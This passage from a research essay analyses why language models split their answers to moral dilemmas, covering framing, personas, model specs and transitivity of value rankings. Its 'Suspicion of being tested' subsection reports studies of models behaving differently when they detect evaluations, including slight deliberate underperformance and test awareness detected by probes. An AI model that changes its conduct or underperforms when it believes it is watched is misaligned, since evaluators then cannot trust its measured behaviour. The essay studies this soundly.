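One defence of the models is that people are sensitive to wording too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* cites experiments in which the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question changed people's moral judgements, and considers it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. Irrelevant surroundings may also affect people. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* describes experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics question the validity of such experiments. The same study found a similar tendency in models. Unpleasant but irrelevant stories raised by 48 percentage points the probability that Gemma 3 4B would judge everyday actions wrong.

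The comparison weakens a common inference, which Oh and Demberg also make, that models can't reason morally about dilemmas if their answers are inconsistent. Many people would fail by the same standard. A framing effect shows that the wording influenced the answer, but the model may also have given weight to honesty or loyalty.

Psychologists vary the order of options because people are sensitive to it. Studies of models need the same precaution, so human framing effects don't excuse an unbalanced experiment. Framing may also affect models and people differently. Oh and Demberg cite earlier work in which typos changed models' survey answers but not people's. Huang cites another study in which models' tendency to give the same answer to opposite questions far exceeded human framing sensitivity.

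The comparison is harder still because each participant in Sauter and Schirmer's survey saw only one version of a scenario. The results show how the group average shifted, but not how many individuals would have changed their minds. The model data, by contrast, come from one system that answered every version. A fair test would give the same people several forms of the nurse's question, far enough apart that they forget their earlier answers, and compare how often they and the model reverse their answers.

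A model's bias can harm users even if people share it. Human advisers differ in how they react to a phrase, so a second opinion offers some protection. If a model reverses its advice whenever the question lists "keep quiet" first, every nurse who phrases it that way is likely to get the same advice.

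## What two peaks may mean and what each explanation predicts

The nurse's case may still produce two clusters of "report" rates after a researcher has balanced the options, asked the same kind of question throughout, and counted non-answers separately so that refusals triggered by framing aren't mistaken for a second opinion. If so, the model may have a sharp decision threshold, read the facts in two ways, or prioritize different moral considerations in different runs. It may also adopt different characters, follow ambiguous principles from its training, or sometimes suspect that it is being tested. More than one of these explanations can be true, and a test helps distinguish them only if they predict different results.

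### One score and a sharp threshold

The simplest explanation needs only one internal process. Suppose the model computes a single score $x$, which is positive when the balance favours reporting and negative when it favours silence. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of reporting:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the sampling formula from the first section for two answers at temperature 1, with $x$ as the difference between their scores. If the difference is 0, each answer has a 50% probability. The higher-scoring answer has an 88% probability if the difference is 2 and 98% if it is 4.

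Now let the score vary from wording to wording and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The scores have one peak, at 0. The density of the resulting probabilities is

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{e^{-x^2/(2\sigma^2)}}{p(1-p)}, \qquad x = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The numerator and denominator are both largest at $p = 50\%$, and the large denominator lowers the density there. The logistic curve is steepest at 0, so it spreads scores near 0 over a wide range of probabilities and squeezes large negative and positive scores into narrow ranges near 0% and 100%.

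To find the peaks, take the logarithm of $f$ and differentiate it with respect to $x$. The slope is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{x}{2}\right) - \frac{x}{\sigma^2}$$

The slope is zero at $x = 0$. For small $x$, $\tanh(x/2)$ is close to $x/2$, so the slope is about $x(1/2 - 1/\sigma^2)$. If the variance $\sigma^2$ is above 2, the density rises on both sides of the middle and reaches a peak on each side. If the variance is 2 or less, the only peak is at 50%.

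| Standard deviation of the score | Variance | Peaks in the probabilities | Share between 40% and 60% | Share below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | One, at 50% | 31% | 3% |
| 1.41 | 2 | One, with a flat top | 23% | 12% |
| 2 | 4 | Near 2% and 98% | 16% | 27% |
| 3 | 9 | Near 0% and 100% | 11% | 46% |
| 5 | 25 | Near 0% and 100% | 6% | 66% |

Two peaks in the output therefore need not mean two internal processes. When the variance of the log-odds is just above 2, the valley between the peaks is shallow. Even at a variance of 4, the density at the peaks is only about 1.9 times the density in the middle, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with 20 wordings. A model that leans one way needs more variance to produce a second peak. At a variance of 4, the second peak disappears once the median probability is above about 74% or below about 26%.

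Temperature can create or remove the peaks because it divides every score. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces a score variance of 4 to 1, which merges the two peaks into one. The sharpness of the model's own choices has the same effect. In Huang's fits, described in the previous section, the score is the model's position plus the push from the question form, divided by $s$. Two peaks appear once the standard deviation of position plus push exceeds $1.41s$. On a scale from −1 to 1, this threshold is 0.04 for the sharpest model ($s = 0.03$) and 1.34 for the most gradual ($s = 0.95$), which is more than any set of values on that scale can have.

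A researcher can undo the logistic function by converting each probability back into log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the answers come from a single bell-shaped score, the log odds form one hump, however far apart the peaks in the probabilities are. Model M's rates of 95% and 5% correspond to log odds of about 2.9 and −2.9. Suppose 20 wordings all gave log odds near one of these values, with none between −2 and 2. A bell curve with the same spread would put about half of the wordings in that gap, so this result would be strong evidence against a single bell-shaped score.

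The check works best with token probabilities. If a model reports in all 100 runs of a wording, its true rate could be 98% or 99.99%, which correspond to log odds of 3.9 and 9.2. Counts of 0 or 100 pile up at the ends of the scale and can look like clusters. A single hump also doesn't prove there is only one process, since two groups of scores merge if their centres are close together.

Sauter and Schirmer found two-peaked probabilities in most of their 22 models, though they judged the shapes from plots without testing for two peaks. Older models such as Llama 2 7B had flatter distributions, while GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B had sharp peaks at the extremes. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that the models are decisive about each scenario, and suggest that training on human preferences penalises noncommittal answers. Their distributions cover hundreds of different dilemmas, so the two peaks partly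 reflect cases that call for different answers. The rest of the split could come from a single score whose variance has grown.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, yet often reversed their choice when a scenario gained emotional detail or an explicit benefit. They interpret this as context overcoming a firm preference, but a small uniform shift in scores could also produce many reversals, because many scores can be near the threshold even when few probabilities are near 50%. If the scores have a standard deviation of 5, for example, only 6% of scenarios fall between 40% and 60%, but adding 2 to every score would reverse about 16% of the choices.

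### Two readings of the facts

Every dilemma leaves out some facts. In the nurse's case, we don't know whether the colleague has made similar errors before, or whether the hospital uses such reports to improve procedures or to dismiss people. A model might assume an isolated slip in some runs and a dangerous pattern in others, and could then reach opposite answers while giving honesty, safety and loyalty the same weight every time.

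If there are two peaks because the replies make different assumptions about a missing fact, stating that fact should leave only one. The researcher could write one version in which this is the colleague's first error in ten years and another in which it is the third this month. Each version should produce a single peak, which may differ between the two. If both peaks remain after the model has correctly repeated the added fact, the explanation fails for that fact. It might still hold for another, so it helps to check what the replies assume before choosing which facts to add.

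A simpler check is to ask the model, under each wording, only the factual question of how likely the colleague is to make another dangerous error. If wording A produces estimates around 60% and wording B around 10%, the two wordings probably suggest different situations. Equal estimates count against the explanation, but less strongly than different estimates support it, because a model may introduce an assumption only once it starts reasoning about what to do.

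Sauter and Schirmer's models may have made such assumptions. Stating the benefits had the largest average effect on their answers, although the original scenario about the gang leader already implies that killing him would save the hostages. If a model had treated the plan's success as uncertain, stating the benefit would have changed its estimate of that chance, but if it had already treated success as certain, the statement could only have made the benefit more prominent. Asking the models for the chance of success in the original scenarios would separate these possibilities.

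### Two moral considerations

A model may also interpret the facts the same way every time but give more weight to honesty in some runs and to loyalty in others. When it reasons in writing, an early sentence about patient safety makes more sentences about safety likely, and the answer tends to favor safety. When it answers immediately, the prompt's wording may determine which consideration has more influence.

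The replies at the two peaks should then agree on the facts and differ in the values they cite. This also helps to distinguish the explanation from a single score near its threshold. A close balance should produce replies that mention both considerations and end differently, whereas a switch between considerations should produce replies that largely neglect one of them. The written reasons may not be the real ones, so this is suggestive evidence at best. (Whether a model's choices across many dilemmas fit a mixture of value rankings is the subject of the next section.)

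The clearest evidence against the explanation would be answers that still split in the control case, where even the colleague wants the nurse to report the error.

Mahajan (2025), in *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for recurring styles of reasoning in conflicts such as public safety against confidentiality. Three open models answered each of three dilemmas ten times, giving 90 replies. Mahajan scored each reply on eleven ethical perspectives, using keywords and similarity to typical statements of each theory. Clustering then produced three styles: rule-based, balanced and pragmatic.

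These styles don't show that any one model switches between considerations. The clusters combine replies from three models to three dilemmas, so a style could belong mainly to one model or one dilemma. The styles also describe the wording of the replies rather than the choices. When Mahajan removed the keyword scores, the new clusters matched the old ones only moderately, at 0.475 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

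*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to showing a division within one model. It presents the same situation in two ways. In one, the model judges what a third person should do. In the other, the model acts in that person's place and gains a practical advantage if it breaks a moral norm. In one example, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that making an honest entry in a record was right, but made the false entry in 20 of 32 runs when it acted.

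The stable judgement suggests that the model understood the facts and the norm, and that the advantage of making the false entry outweighed the norm only in some runs. But the options appeared in a new random order in every run, so a preference for a position or letter could explain some of the split in its answers. With 32 runs, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points. The second version also tells the model that it is a particular person, and the role itself may have changed its behaviour.

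### Adopted characters and roles

Language models learn from text by and about many kinds of people, and can answer as many different characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied how several models represent these characters in their activations. The characters differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Models sometimes drifted away from this assistant character, often in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own workings. A distressed message from the nurse might therefore bring out a different character than a neutral message would, and the two characters might give different advice.

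If the two peaks come from the model answering as different characters, the replies at each peak should also differ in ways that have nothing to do with the dilemma, such as tone, self-description or answers to unrelated moral questions. Keeping the model in one character should remove one of the peaks. If both peaks remained within every character, that would count against this explanation.

Assigning a character to a model can change its moral answers. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 character descriptions and a standard questionnaire about moral values, with 30 questions answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Every model answered each question ten times as each character, for 30,000 replies per model. This design separates the spread within a character from the spread between characters,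 much as the earlier comparison of M and N separates differences between runs from differences between wordings.

When a model answered repeatedly as the same character, the typical standard deviation ranged from about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.30 for DeepSeek V3 and two Grok models. Between characters, it ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04 points. Even in the least stable models, answers varied more than twice as much between characters as between repeated runs. But the temperature was only 0.1, and the spread within a character grew quickly at higher temperatures. The questionnaire also covers general principles rather than conflicts, and a large spread across 100 characters does not mean that their answers form two groups.

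Roles can also strongly influence answers to conflicts. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models conflicts between values such as security and independence. For example, a model had to discuss a government plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, both neutrally and in the roles of a security official and a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of ten models and ten values, the model expressed the value most in the role that favours it and least in the opposing role, with the neutral answer in between. Value expression differed between the two roles by an average of 2.46 points on a six-point scale.

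This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the role descriptions already include the desired values. One role is a strategist "focused on maximizing state power and resource control", and the prompts ask the model to argue for that side. The result mostly shows that models follow such instructions. Descriptions that do not mention the conflict make a better test. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged who was to blame in everyday dilemmas after receiving an age, a political ideology or a personality. Sixty-year-old characters tended to blame the narrator more. With GPT-4o, authoritarian-right characters were the harshest and libertarian-left ones were more lenient.

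A character can also make answers more extreme without changing which side they favour. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation*, da Silva, Minetto and colleagues (2026) had a small vision model rate the mood of 50 city photographs on a five-point scale while playing 24 characters who differed in gender, income, politics and personality. The model put 77.8% of its ratings in the two extreme categories when playing a character and 65% to 66% when it had none, compared with 35.3% for people. Yet the ratings hardly differed between characters. Income and personality had modest effects, politics had a negligible one and gender had no measurable effect. A chart of all the ratings would show two peaks, but they would mostly reflect the difference between pleasant and unpleasant photographs.

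There is little direct evidence that changes of character explain divided answers to ordinary dilemmas. Researchers assigned the characters in all these experiments on answers, so none shows a model switching character by itself between runs of one dilemma and changing its moral choice as a result. *The Assistant Axis* examines unprompted drift, but the outcome was harmful or bizarre behaviour rather than a different answer to a balanced conflict.

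### Ambiguous developer principles

Developers train models partly on documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. If two principles in such a document conflict and the document doesn't rank them, training may reward different answers to similar cases. A model could then learn both answers, and small details of wording might determine which one it gives.

If the two peaks come from the document of principles a model was trained on, its answers should often be divided where the principles conflict or are vague, and rarely in equally difficult cases that the document settles. Models trained on the same document should give divided answers in many of the same cases. If answers were divided just as often in the settled cases, that would be evidence against this explanation.

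Zhang, Sleight and colleagues ran the largest search for such gaps in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had three models write requests in which the two values conflict. Further versions made the user favour one side, such as a user who wants a paragraph for the board promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

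Twelve models answered the scenarios: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers used this scale to rate the actual answers. They then calculated the standard deviation of the models' ratings for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the models diverged markedly in more than 70,000.

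The researchers then compared the answers of the five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) classified each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority label stood. An answer "failed" if it was non-compliant or ambiguous. The table is based on 1,000 scenarios from each group.

| Scenarios | All five OpenAI models passed | All five failed |
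|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Failure by all five models was 4.6 times as common in the last group as in the random selection. When the researchers sorted scenarios by level of disagreement, the rate of these failures rose more than 13-fold, from 0.7% at the lowest level to 9.7% at the highest. The reported 5- to 13-fold increase in violations comes from these two comparisons.

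Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that joint failures are a sign of faults in the document. If five models try different approaches and all fail, perhaps no approach could have satisfied every principle. For instance, the Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but to withhold dangerous information. A request with both a legitimate research use and a risk of misuse then has no fully compliant answer. But difficult scenarios might cause both disagreement and failure even if the document were clear. And at the highest level of disagreement, all five models failed in fewer than one scenario in ten.

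The judges often interpreted the document differently. Any two agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of answers and o3 with 35.5%. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the model's outline because it contained no falsehoods, while another objected to the omissions. Such differences may be a sign that the principles are vague, but they also make the failure rates depend on which model is judging.

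In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the researchers add that the values came from Claude's conversations and that they used Claude models for most of the judging of disagreement. They also say they cannot attribute the differences only to gaps in the principles, since training data and methods vary too.

The stress test's main limitation as evidence about two peaks is that it measures disagreement between models rather than division within one. Two models might disagree without either being divided, if one always defends equal prices for rich and poor customers and the other always defends higher profits. Identical models can also appear to disagree, because the disagreement score uses a single rating per model for each value. If five models all behaved like N and each received a 0 or a 6 with equal probability, at least two of their ratings would differ 15 times out of 16.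 To use the stress test as evidence about one model, a researcher would have to run that model many times on both the high-disagreement scenarios and equally difficult ones that the Model Spec settles.

### Suspicion of being tested

A model may give the answer an evaluator seems likely to approve when a prompt looks like a test. If some wordings of the nurse's case look like exam questions and others like messages from a worried person, this difference alone could produce two clusters. Changing the signs of a test while keeping the moral facts the same should then change the answers. If the two clusters remain across a range of such changes, the signs of a test are unlikely to be the cause.

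Suspicion might also change how far a model's values influence its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause, even though the prompt asked for accuracy. A model that suspected it was being tested for accuracy might try harder to resist this influence, but a moral conflict has no accurate answer to aim for.

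Studies of harmful requests show how hard it is to choose the right cue. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 35 open models. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, and so did telling them that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 points in Qwen2-7B. A researcher who added only "this is real" to the nurse's case could not attribute a change in the answers to less suspicion, because the phrase may also raise the apparent stakes.

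The direction of the effect also depends on the task. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that knew about an evaluation distorted information less and took fewer risky steps, but also underperformed slightly more. In the nurse's case, an evaluator might just as easily want respect for safety rules as compassion for a colleague. Suspicion predicts two peaks only if the model has some idea which answer the evaluator prefers.

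Asking a model whether it is being tested can make it suspect a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested whether models would help conceal crimes, then repeated the prompt and also asked whether the situation was an evaluation or real use. GPT-5.2 called it an evaluation in seven of ten runs and was unsure in three. But the transcripts showed that models treated the added question itself as a sign of a test, so the replies did not reveal what they had suspected before they were asked.

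A reply that doesn't mention testing is not good evidence that the model failed to recognise a test, either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked an ordinary conversation and a test prompt in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to 1,000 honesty-test prompts contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The probe's score for a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the reply mentioned testing (below 0.19 in absolute value).

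The low correlation may partly reflect the probe. It might respond to the format of a benchmark question rather than to anything like suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that many models became worse at recognising tests once format no longer gave the answer away. For the nurse's case, it follows only that a researcher should not rule out suspicion because the written reasoning never mentions it. (A later section deals with internal evidence of conflict.)

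Suspicion of being tested may also depend on the character a model adopts. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character designed to be wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Each character answered each item only once, in one long conversation that made the test increasingly obvious, so this is only an illustration. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed test awareness directly by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations. The effects on compliance with harmful requests differed between models.

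There is even less evidence on test suspicion in moral dilemmas than on characters. These studies covered harmful requests, concealed crimes, honesty tests and numerical estimates. None shows that suspicion divides a model's answers to a balanced moral conflict into two peaks.

### Comparing the explanations

A model close to its threshold may change its answers after almost any added sentence, so a change alone does not confirm an explanation. The researcher should compare it with the effect of an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The added material also must not settle the dilemma by itself. To hold the character constant, for example, "an experienced hospital adviser" is better than "a campaigner for patient safety", who would be expected to put safety first.

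Some explanations overlap. For example, training that clearly ranks honesty above loyalty would both remove an ambiguity in the principles and settle which consideration should prevail. Comparing models trained on different documents may help separate the two explanations, but such models usually differ in other ways too.

The table gives each explanation's simplest prediction for peaks that appear between wordings, as they do in M. "Settled cases" are conflicts of similar difficulty for which the developer's principles give a clear answer.

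| Explanation | State the missing facts | Keep one character | Vary the signs of a test | Use settled cases | Plot the log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp threshold | All scores may shift together | Two peaks remain | Small shift at most | One peak if scores are far from zero | One hump |
| Two readings of the facts | One peak in each version | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | Two peaks if facts are still missing | Two clusters |
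| Two moral considerations | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | Fewer divided cases | Two clusters |
| Adopted characters | Two peaks remain | One peak | Two peaks remain | Two peaks if characters differ on the rule | Two clusters |
| Ambiguous principles | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | One peak | Two clusters |
| Suspicion of a test | Two peaks remain | Two peaks remain | Wordings move from one peak to the other | Two peaks if the evaluator seems to want another answer | Two clusters |

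## Testing whether choices follow one ranking of values, several or none

If the answers to the nurse's case have two peaks because the model puts patient safety first in some runs and loyalty first in others, those priorities should also affect its choices in other dilemmas. A model that switches between rankings of values would choose less consistently across many conflicts than a model with one settled ranking. Researchers can look for such patterns in the choices without trusting the reasons a model gives.

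### Transitivity and cycles

A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Suppose a model compares the nurse's options two at a time and prefers reporting the error to talking to the colleague, talking to keeping quiet, and keeping quiet to reporting. These preferences form a cycle, so the final choice depends on the order of the comparisons. A nurse who follows these preferences and compares reporting with talking, then the winner with keeping quiet, ends up keeping quiet. A nurse who starts with talking and keeping quiet ends up reporting. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) treats transitivity as a testable condition of rational choice, since no numerical scale of value can reproduce a cycle.

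Models often vary their answers, so a test has to specify how much variation it allows. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Katelyn Wasson and colleagues apply three standards. Let $p_{xy}$ be the probability that a model puts $x$ above $y$. The "weak utility model" requires a single ranking that the language model follows at least half the time on every pair, so $p_{xy} \ge 0.5$ whenever $x$ ranks above $y$. The "high certainty model" raises the threshold to 0.9. The "general random utility model" allows a mixture, in which each choice follows a ranking $r$ drawn with probability $w_r$:

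$$p_{xy} = \sum_{r:\ x \text{ above } y} w_r$$

A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model ranks honesty (A), loyalty (B) and compassion (C) in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often.

| Ranking used | Honesty or loyalty? | Loyalty or compassion? | Honesty or compassion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Honesty | Loyalty | Honesty |
| BCA | Loyalty | Loyalty | Compassion |
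| CAB | Honesty | Compassion | Compassion |
| Majority | Honesty, 2/3 | Loyalty, 2/3 | Compassion, 2/3 |

A model's majority choices may form a cycle, favoring honesty over loyalty, loyalty over compassion, and compassion over honesty. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox, and it can occur even when every voter ranks the options consistently. A cycle therefore rules out a single ranking of values, but the model's answers could still come from a mixture of rankings.

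Mixtures have limits too. The rankings that put A above B and B above C must have a combined share of at least $p_{AB} + p_{BC} - 1$, and all of them put A above C. Any mixture must therefore satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \le 1$$

The example above gives exactly 1, so it just fits. These four sets of probabilities show how the standards can disagree:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | One ranking, half the time | One ranking, 90% | Mixture |
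|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Fits | Fails | Fails |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | Fits | Fits | Fails |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Fits | Fails | Fits |

In the third row, the model follows the ranking ABC almost perfectly but misses the mixture standard by one percentage point. In the last row, a model that flips a coin for every answer meets two of the three standards.

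### Seven principles and five models

Wasson and colleagues took seven principles from moral foundations theory, which divides morality into a few basic concerns. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used one-sentence vignettes that each described a violation of one principle, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats (physical care) or an American ambassador joking abroad about how stupid Americans are (loyalty). The model had to say which of two violations was morally worse.

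Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair at six levels of severity, based on human ratings, and presented it in both orders. This gave 12 choice sets per model and 60 across all models. They took the choice probabilities from the first token, with reasoning switched off.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking, half the time | One ranking, 90% | Mixture | Severity levels with the same result in both orders |
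|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 | 4 of 30 |

Far more sets formed a ranking (36 of 60) than chance would produce. If the majority on each of the 21 pairs were random, only 0.24% of sets would form a ranking, so the expected number out of 60 would be well below one. But most of these rankings were loose, since only eight sets met the 90% standard.

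Wasson and colleagues conclude from the 13 sets in the mixture column that models show little evidence of drawing on several rankings. That column is hard to interpret because a set fails the test if it deviates from a mixture by more than rounding error. At least three of the eight sets that met the 90% standard failed, even though choices that follow one ranking that closely are clearly structured. Measuring how far each set lies from the nearest mixture would be more informative than a pass or fail.

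The order of the vignettes had a large effect. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the two vignettes in each pair changed the ranking or, where there was no ranking, changed which triples of principles violated transitivity. This count includes any change, however small. At the highest severity, for example, GPT-5.2's two rankings differed only in the order of authority and sanctity, which were fifth and sixth of seven.

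Other rankings changed drastically. At the fourth severity level, Grok ranked physical care first in one presentation and second to last in the other. Between the two rankings, 18 of the 21 pairs reversed. In those pairs, Grok favoured the same number, "1" or "2", both times, even though it stood for a different vignette. A preference for a position can even produce what looks like a perfect ranking. If a researcher builds the pairs from a fixed list and always puts the earlier principle first, a model that always answers "1" will reproduce the list and meet all three standards. Only swapping the order within each pair reveals the problem, because the ranking then reverses.

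Physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, but people had rated the physical-care violation as worse than the loyalty violation at every severity level. A model may therefore put physical care above loyalty only because killing cats is worse than telling a rude joke. This difference doesn't affect the tests of transitivity, which check only whether some ranking exists.

### What averaging does

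Studies of moral choices often average over scenarios and presentation orders. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 choice sets, four of the five models met both the half-the-time standard and the mixture standard. Llama 4 met neither, and no model's average reached 90%. Gemini's average fitted a mixture even though none of its 12 sets did. The four models that met both standards all ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people do.

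The researchers call this an aggregation artifact and say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets. That is true for Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking at the fourth severity level in both presentation orders.

Averaging favours the mixture test because the average of several mixtures is always another mixture. Averaging can therefore turn a failure into a pass, but never a set of passes into a failure. With the single-ranking test, it can do either. Suppose one choice set gives A over B 90%, B over C 60% and A over C 90%, which fits the ranking ABC. Another gives 20%, 90% and 0% for the same pairs, which fits BCA. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, which form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

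But averaging can also uncover a real ranking. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 70% for A over C, and that listing an option first adds 30 points to its probability. If A is listed first against B, B against C, and C against A, the model picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 40%, which is a cycle. Reversing the order in each pair gives 30%, 30% and 100%, a cycle in the other direction. Averaging the two sets of results recovers the original probabilities and the ranking ABC. Averaging over presentation orders therefore removes the effect of order, while averaging over severity levels combines answers about different acts. Because the study averaged all 12 sets in one step, its results don't show how much of their consistency came from each kind of averaging. A better analysis would average the two orders within each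 severity level and test the six resulting sets.

### Evidence for several rankings

Two months earlier, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about mixtures in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. In the moral task, taken from the Moral Machine, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. In the others they compared jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random letters as labels.

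The first test used a stricter form of transitivity than the half-the-time standard. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise satisfies this rule. The seven models broke it more often than such a score would explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

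Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings:

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of choices that follow ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the previous section, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model picks between the two options with equal probability. To guard against overfitting, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

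The two studies are compatible because they use different tests. The half-the-time standard requires only that the probabilities favor the higher-ranked option, while a single set of scores has to predict how large they are. A model can therefore meet the half-the-time standard and still be easier to predict with two rankings. The exact mixture test rejects a set of probabilities for a tiny deviation, whereas a fitted mixture only has to predict better than the alternative it is compared with.

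The number of rankings in the moral task varied widely between models. Chawla and colleagues measure it with an effective count, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for every choice and 2 if two rankings share the choices equally. The count was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 1.9 for Gemma 3 12B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is doubtful because, in simulations, the method reliably recovered up to four rankings but did worse with five. Gemma 4 tended to protect children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. Its ranking resembled the most common one in the human data, which accounted for 59% of people's choices. Another 26% followed a ranking that favored doctors and executives. Gemma 3's two rankings matched neither of these.

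Several findings weaken the case that these rankings represent competing values. The mixture fitted to OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations used an effective 4.9 rankings, though no values are at stake there. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in another, which the researchers describe as structured confusion. Gemma 4 broke the strict rule on the Moral Machine under every wording and order, yet its fitted mixture used only one ranking, so something other than a switch between rankings must have caused the violations. The mixtures also pool answers to different wordings, some of which gave the model a role to play, so a change of wording could appear as a change of ranking. The researchers say the mixture components still lack independent validation.

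### Linked questions

Some mixtures of rankings can't be detected from separate answers. Suppose a model follows the ranking ABC in half of its runs and CBA in the other half. In every pair, it will choose each option 50% of the time, and so will a model that picks at random with equal probability. More runs won't distinguish the two models, because their probabilities are identical on every pair. Both studies described above asked each comparison in a separate call.

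Asking all three questions within one run can distinguish the two models. The mixture produces only two patterns of answers, ABC and CBA. The coin-flipper produces all eight possible patterns equally often, and two of them are cycles, so a quarter of its runs should contain a cycle. The chance that it produces no cycles in 20 runs is about 0.3%.

The model can see its earlier answers and may avoid contradicting them. Suppose it chooses between A and B, and between B and C, by coin flip. For A against C, it then gives the answer consistent with the first two, or flips again if both answers are consistent. It will never produce a cycle, but only half of its runs will give ABC or CBA. The rest will put B first or last, which the mixture never does. The chance that this model would give ABC or CBA in all of twenty runs is about one in a million. The useful evidence is therefore a correlation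 between answers that can vary independently without contradiction, such as A over B and B over C.

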